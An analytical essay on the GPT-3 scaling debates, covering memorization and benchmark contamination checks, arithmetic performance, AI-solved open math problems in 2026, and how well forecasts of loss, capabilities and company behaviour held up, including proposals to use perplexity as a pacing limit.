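There are other reasons not to rely on the 79-gigabyte estimate. The models behind it had at most 20 million parameters, and GPT-3 had nearly 9,000 times as many. They also went through their data hundreds of times, and Morris and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on capacity. The figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels, which would give GPT-3 a capacity of only 17 gigabytes.

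A better reason to doubt wholesale copying is that GPT-3 had so little opportunity for it. When Morris and colleagues moved on to real text without duplicates, they could easily extract small datasets from the models. But once the training set was large enough, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages outside it.

### Test answers in the training data

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent contamination by removing the test questions from the training data, but a bug in the filter left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They therefore made a clean version of each test, leaving out every example that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, and compared GPT-3's scores on the clean and full versions.

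The method flagged more than half of the examples in a quarter of the tests, but in most cases the scores hardly changed. Many of the overlaps were harmless. In three reading tests it flagged over 90% of the examples, and in every case the team inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers. LAMBADA, where GPT-3 had one of its best results, overlapped substantially with the training data, but the clean score was within half a point of the original.

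Two results looked more suspicious. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, GPT-3's score fell by 3 points without the flagged examples. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar fall, so those examples may simply have been easier. The training data also contained, in a different format, 132 of the Winograd puzzles, which ask what a pronoun refers to. OpenAI marked both results with an asterisk and dropped several other tests because nearly all of their text was in the training data.

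This was a serious check, and it makes contamination an unlikely explanation for GPT-3's results as a whole. But it can't detect reworded questions, and the clean examples may happen to be easier, which would hide some score inflation.

*Task Contamination* (2023) offers some independent evidence. The original GPT-3 scored 47% in its few-shot tests on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, and 50.5% on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 55% and 52.7%. A later version reached 96% and 83%. Whatever explains that rise, the original can't have been relying much on stored answers in these tests. But Brown and colleagues had reported 92% on COPA for the original model, so the prompt evidently makes a big difference, and a low score is weak evidence about what a model has stored.

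Another approach is to change the questions. *ConStat* (2024) compares a model's score on a test with its scores on reworded questions, on new questions of the same kind and on other tests of the same skill. InternLM-2-7b, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 62% on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. Its results on other tests suggested that this was about 19 points too high, but neither rewording the questions nor writing new ones in the same style made a clear difference. The same model showed no inflation on a test of science questions. A model can evidently become good at one test without having stored its answers, and a study that only rewords the questions would not detect the inflated score.

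### Arithmetic

Sums are a useful test of pattern matching because researchers can generate many new ones. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 2,000 random problems of each type, with 50 worked examples in the prompt. It got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit additions, 25–26% of four-digit additions and 9–10% of five-digit additions.

OpenAI's researchers then searched the training data for the three-digit problems, written with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus", and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Even if GPT-3 had memorized all 17, they would account for less than one point of its 80.2% score on three-digit addition. The search would have missed a sum written another way, such as in a table, but there are a million possible three-digit additions, and GPT-3 probably hadn't seen most of them in any form. There are only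 10,000 two-digit additions, so its perfect score on those is less impressive.

When GPT-3 got sums wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1, which Brown and colleagues took as a sign that it was calculating and not looking up answers. Memorizing the sums of single digits and applying them column by column can't fully explain GPT-3's results, though it could produce the same error. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to ten or more, so a model that never carried would get at most 55% of two-digit sums right, and 0.55² ≈ 30% of three-digit ones. GPT-3 did far better, so it must usually have carried.

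But GPT-3 had not learned a fully general procedure. If it made errors at the same rate for every digit, its 80% accuracy on three-digit problems would imply about 75% on four digits and 69% on five; its actual scores were far lower.

Part of this drop probably comes from how GPT-3's input is split into tokens, which are common strings of characters rather than single digits. One four-digit number may be a single token and the next may be two uneven pieces, which makes it difficult to line up the columns for addition. OpenAI's later model GPT-3.5 splits long numbers into groups of three from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. It got 75.6% of long additions right in this form and 97.8% when commas forced the groups to start from the right, as in 8,302,080. GPT-3's scores therefore probably understate what it had learned about addition. Tokenization also affected its word puzzles,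 and may be why it could hardly ever reverse the letters of a word.

### Do common numbers get better answers?

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues thought that searching for exact phrases was too narrow a check, so they counted how often each number appeared anywhere in the Pile. They compared these counts with GPT-J's accuracy on arithmetic problems that began with each number. A model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 percentage points.

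With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of multiplications right, and its accuracy was 78 points higher on the most common tenth of numbers than on the least common tenth. It got 88% of additions right, with a gap of 17 points. There was almost no gap for converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, when the prompt had eight examples. The gap shrank as the rule got easier, which suggests that GPT-J had learned some rules and relied on familiarity for the rest.

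This is the best evidence that GPT-3 was only matching patterns, but it isn't conclusive. Common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. GPT-J is also about 29 times smaller than GPT-3, and in OpenAI's tests arithmetic improved sharply between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

nostalgebraist had raised a subtler doubt in 2020. Suppose that GPT-3 really could add. It must then have learned addition during pretraining, and 50 examples in the prompt could only tell it that addition was wanted. nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth example could convey that the first 49 had not. On this view, arithmetic was a poor way to demonstrate learning from examples, even if GPT-3 had memorized nothing. The scores mostly bear this out, since GPT-3 got 77% of two-digit additions right with no examples and 99.6% with one. Brown and colleagues themselves said it was unclear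 whether the model learned new tasks from its prompt or only recognised old ones.

A better test would use an operation that the model has to work out from the examples. Razeghi and colleagues came close to this by replacing the word "plus" with a # symbol. GPT-J got 8% right with two examples and 26% with 16, but it got 89% right with 16 examples of ordinary addition. The examples helped, but most of its skill at addition depended on familiar wording.

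nostalgebraist (2021), in the discussion under *larger language models may disappoint you*, later suggested how a model could seem to reason without a general rule. Pretraining first teaches it real regularities such as grammar, which then allow it to store a vast amount of text in compressed form. Its answer to a new question is something like an average over the many stored texts that resemble it. The discussion was partly about an experiment by another user, janus, who had asked GPT-3 to sort lists of five numbers. It succeeded 28% of the time with a plain description of the task, 50% with ten examples, and 76% with no examples but a prompt that looked like programming documentation.

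janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned to sort and sometimes failed to access the ability. nostalgebraist thought the inconsistency showed that it was averaging over remembered programming tutorials. Both accounts fit these figures. Much longer lists would help to separate them, because a sorting procedure should still work on them while an average over short tutorial examples should not.

### Problems that nobody had solved

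If nobody had answered a question, its answer can't have been in the training data. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that results on ten more open problems followed that summer. Yuen (2026) recalled in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* having spent a couple of years in graduate school on one of them, a problem about quantum games.

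The other solved problems that Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* include three more of Erdős's questions, all in graph theory, and a geometry problem about the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes in every dimension. Another result is about the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point. The model proved that even a fairly rough approximation is hard to compute, which matters for cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers.

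In August, OpenAI's Noam Brown said, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that the company had also tried other major problems without success. Those failures matter for judging how reliable these systems are, but not whether they only copy, since a single new proof shows that a model can produce an answer that was not in its training text.

It is more debatable whether the proofs also refute the pattern-matching charge, because a model could have produced them by combining known techniques in a new way. But human mathematicians do this too, and Quanta Magazine called the unit distance result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant area. If that counts as pattern matching, it is hard to say what the charge means for current systems. The proofs of 2026 do not settle how GPT-3 did arithmetic in 2020, because GPT-3 had no reinforcement learning and had not been trained to reason at length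 before answering.

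## What do the debates teach about forecasting AI progress?

By December 2026, many predictions from the scaling debates could be checked. Participants had forecast three things, often without separating them: how far a model's loss would fall, what a model with a given loss could do, and how companies would respond. Loss is the easiest to forecast because it can be calculated from compute using a scaling law. There is no comparable formula for abilities or corporate decisions.

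### Human-level text prediction by 2027?

In a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern made the most explicit calculation of the period, estimating how much compute a language model would need to predict text as well as a person does. The estimate required a figure for human loss, which Gwern could not find for the relevant kind of web text.

Gwern estimated human loss from results on other tests, which are given as perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0 with no examples and 1.92 with several. OpenAI had put human perplexity between 1 and 2, without giving a source. Gwern guessed that GPT-3's error was about twice a human's, which would make human loss half of GPT-3's 1.73, or about 0.86.

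GPT-3's fitted curve then gives the compute, as a multiple x of GPT-3's own:

2.57 × (3,640 × x)^−0.048 = 0.86, so x ≈ 2.2 million

Gwern assumed that the compute in the largest training runs would double every 3.4 months. At that rate, compute would grow by a factor of 2.2 million in about 21 doublings, or six years. Gwern counted 22 doublings and arrived at 2027.

Gwern called this extrapolation irresponsible, and it is easy to see why. The exponent is so small that a slight change in the target has a huge effect on the compute. If human loss is 1.0 instead of 0.86, the requirement falls by a factor of

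(1.0 / 0.86)^(1 / 0.048) ≈ 23

to about 95,000 times GPT-3's compute. Keeping the target at 0.86 but using the exponent from OpenAI's earlier paper, 0.050, cuts the requirement from 2.2 million to 1.2 million.

These choices affect the date less than they affect the required compute. A 23-fold reduction in compute removes only four or five doublings, or about 15 months at Gwern's rate. The assumed rate matters far more, since 21 doublings at one a year would take until 2041. Gwern also calculated that the compute would have cost around $10 trillion in 2020. If the cost of a given level of performance halved every 16 months, that would fall to about $1 billion by 2038. The same requirement would therefore be met in 2027 if spending kept rising steeply, or in 2038 if developers waited for the price to drop.

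Compute grew much more slowly than the 2027 version assumed. Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-laws paper and now works at the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is at most about 320 times GPT-3's compute, or eight doublings instead of the assumed 21. Other developers may have used more, but the shortfall is a factor of nearly 7,000. Even so, leading models were settling open problems in mathematics that year. Either they reached human-level text prediction with far less compute than the curve implied, or this kind of work did not require human-level prediction.

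Gwern's mix-up of base-2 and natural logarithms affects another forecast in the essay, but not the 2.2 million figure, which uses only GPT-3's loss. Gwern projected that a thousandfold increase in compute would reduce the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, a fall of nearly 30%, and compared this with a fall of about 50% between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The earlier fall was actually about 25%, so the projected fall is slightly larger than the previous one, which makes Gwern's case for expecting new abilities a little stronger.

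### Grading the written predictions

Gwern's forecasts about companies were less accurate than those about technology. In 2020 Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach to research because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. This still looked right five months after the GPT-3 paper, when no other published model of the same kind exceeded the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's older Turing-NLG. But in May 2022, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern reported that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling.

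The 2022 essay also made predictions for the following two years and beyond, and Gwern later added bracketed comments on how well many of them had held up. In July 2021, nostalgebraist made a sceptical forecast in *larger language models may disappoint you*. The table shows grades for some of the predictions from both pieces.

| Forecast | By | About | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute and data will keep lowering loss | nostalgebraist, 2021 | Loss | Right |
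| GPT-3 is unlikely to start an arms race | Gwern, 2020 | Companies | Wrong within a few years |
| Large firms will be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models | Gwern, 2022 | Companies | Wrong |
| Letting models reason step by step will bring further gains | Gwern, 2022 | Abilities | Right |
| Automated theorem proving may be close to a sudden improvement | Gwern, 2022 | Abilities | Right, but only a "perhaps" |
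| Continual learning will come naturally from training large models online | Gwern, 2022 | Abilities | Not in practical use by 2025 |
| The largest vision models will resist images designed to fool them | Gwern, 2022 | Abilities | Unproven by 2025 |
| Larger models will have a great impact | nostalgebraist, 2021 | Abilities | Right |
| They will stay relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and little will come of it | nostalgebraist, 2021 | Abilities | Wrong for the systems of 2026 |
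| They won't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 is not | nostalgebraist, 2021 | Abilities | No agreed test |

Gwern considers the prediction about large firms the most important of those that were wrong. The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 panicked these firms into releasing their own models. Gwern doesn't regret the mistake, because nobody, even at OpenAI, foresaw how popular a somewhat improved model with a more convenient interface would be. This excuses Gwern for not foreseeing the event, but not for ruling it out by stating the prediction flatly, without a probability. The same essay also predicted at least one major surprise, and Gwern now thinks this was ChatGPT. Such a vague forecast is worth little, because even an event that proves another of the essay's predictions wrong can count as a success for it.

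nostalgebraist accepted more of Gwern's argument than the title of the essay suggests. It grants that loss will keep falling, and that a model which had learned every pattern in human text would have a large share of human abilities. The disagreement was about speed. The abilities that people care about might depend on the very last sliver of loss, which no affordable amount of compute would reach. On most of OpenAI's tests, nostalgebraist pointed out, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned for each task. Larger models might also score better on a few-shot test because they are better at guessing which task the examples represent, and not because they are better at the task.

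By the time the essay appeared in November 2021, nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed it. The forecast about reasoning looks wrong if it covers every system built around a language model. It is harder to say whether it was wrong about larger text predictors. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. nostalgebraist had also written that language models might become parts of an AGI, which is closer to what happened than the rest of the forecast.

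### Was GPT-3 on trend?

In November 2021 Gwern argued with people who thought GPT-3 had simply continued existing trends. The exchange grew out of a discussion between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI risk researchers, about how abruptly AI would transform the world. Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps in what matters, while Christiano expected most trends to hold.

The argument that GPT-3 fit an existing trend relied on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for testing language models. On a graph of the best results over time, GPT-3 was ahead of the trend line by only a year or two of ordinary progress. Gwern replied that this number was not interesting in itself. People cared about GPT-3 because it could pick up a task from a few examples, and nothing on the graph showed that this ability would appear at GPT-3's size rather than at a tenth or ten times that size. Gwern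 challenged the other side to predict what the best models could do in two years.

Those who saw a trend answered that failing to predict few-shot prompting would count against them only if they had predicted it wouldn't happen. They also pointed out that some abilities follow loss closely. When people rated how sensible and specific a Google chatbot's replies were, the ratings rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. Christiano was willing to forecast benchmark scores and revenue, and the sceptics were asked to name a jump they expected and he did not, so that the two sides could bet on it.

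Both sides had a point, because they were talking about different quantities. A trend in one quantity is only useful for predicting another if someone knows how the two are related. In chess and Go this is known. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A program that improves steadily from 400 points below the world champion to 400 points above goes from scoring 9% to 91% against the champion. Anyone with a graph of the ratings could have predicted roughly when the wins would come, even though they may seem sudden. Nobody had an equivalent formula for few-shot prompting. Developers also enlarge their models in big steps, so they can miss the early part of a curve, as OpenAI did with arithmetic.

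Gwern complained in a December 2020 note in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that hardly any researcher would go on record about which abilities a model with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would have. That complaint has held up well. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest in which forecasters predicted scores at future dates on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition maths problems. A year later the best score on MATH was far higher than they had predicted. This is only one benchmark over one year, but it shows that forecasters can be badly wrong even with a precise question and a published record of past scores.

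### Loss as a yardstick in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist revived the idea of measuring progress by loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share, and published OpenAI's own figures. Under this proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

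The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase, so they cannot be compared with GPT-3's loss of 1.73 on ordinary text. Pachocki also describes what each model added. For example, KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists GPT-3.5 with a loss of about 0.99 and fluent conversation. Forecasters lacked this kind of table in 2020, but Pachocki compiled it afterwards, and it does not directly show what the next model will be able to do.

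Even loss turned out to be hard to predict from the date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to figures OpenAI prepared for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the first line would have badly underestimated progress in 2026.

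This does not refute the scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data rather than to time. A commenter on the forum LessWrong plausibly suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied the accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. If so, the trend broke because of events inside one company, and a forecaster would have needed to know about them as well as the formula. Measurement problems may also have contributed. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the graph.

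Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve too and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit because it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that they could use the time to find better training methods.

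In Lorica's example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. If these are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one scale, the 22-point gap equals about 16 months of progress by the leading models at the recent rate of 16.6 points a year.

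In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov tried to measure how much improvement loss does not capture. He or she fitted the Epoch scores of 19 reasoning models with openly available parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to each model's release date and its base model's loss. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open models improved overall. The results were similar whether the test text was code or web pages, so the choice of text is probably not the main weakness of Pachocki's measure. The result may not carry over to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit on loss pushed those companies to concentrate on everything else.

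A developer could also raise a model's perplexity on purpose. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Pachocki had already conceded several other problems: companies' figures are hard to compare, they don't correspond to particular dangers, they ignore progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. Larsen and colleagues still thought a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing. Kaplan's objections seem to me to rule out using loss alone, but not publishing it.

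The Epoch index avoids some of these problems because it measures what finished models can do, but its trend has also changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that this acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models did not speed up by a similar factor until late 2025. On this reading, each company got one boost from reinforcement learning at a different time, and a single line through the best scores hides the difference in timing.

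Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 almost exactly a year earlier, so at 16.6 points a year, the expected score was about 170. The record is only slightly above the trend, given that Epoch's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro alone runs from 151.5 to 158.4. Forecasting the index a year ahead would have worked fairly well here, but it would not have shown which open problems in mathematics would be solved.

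### What is forum opinion worth?

A discussion on r/MachineLearning is weak evidence about the future. People with strong views have more reason to join in. Votes show what readers liked at the time, and nobody adjusts them when the outcome is known. Readers can't grade a comment that scaling is a dead end, or that it will lead to AGI, unless the commenter also specifies what will happen and by when. Forums can still carry useful forecasts, such as the 2022 predictions that Gwern first posted on Reddit, because many of those were specific and Gwern went back to check them.

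Forums are also a poor guide to what researchers believe. The NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022 asked language researchers for their own views and to guess their colleagues' views. Respondents overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling could solve practically any important problem in the field. Gwern had similarly complained that year that opponents of scaling saw themselves as a powerless minority when they were still the large majority. A few prominent enthusiasts can make belief in scaling seem more common than it is. A few dismissive posts may also have led Gwern to think that the reception of GPT-3 was more hostile than it was.

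Surveys correct for some of this, but they measure opinion, not accuracy. In a 2025 survey for a panel of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, most respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That prediction is hard to grade because the result depends on whether "current approaches" includes reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and on what counts as AGI.

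In a survey published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a more precise question: when will AI outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation? Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before that autumn's results in mathematics, and might give earlier dates now. But the question covers every such occupation, so even a system that can prove theorems that no mathematician has proved may be far from meeting it.
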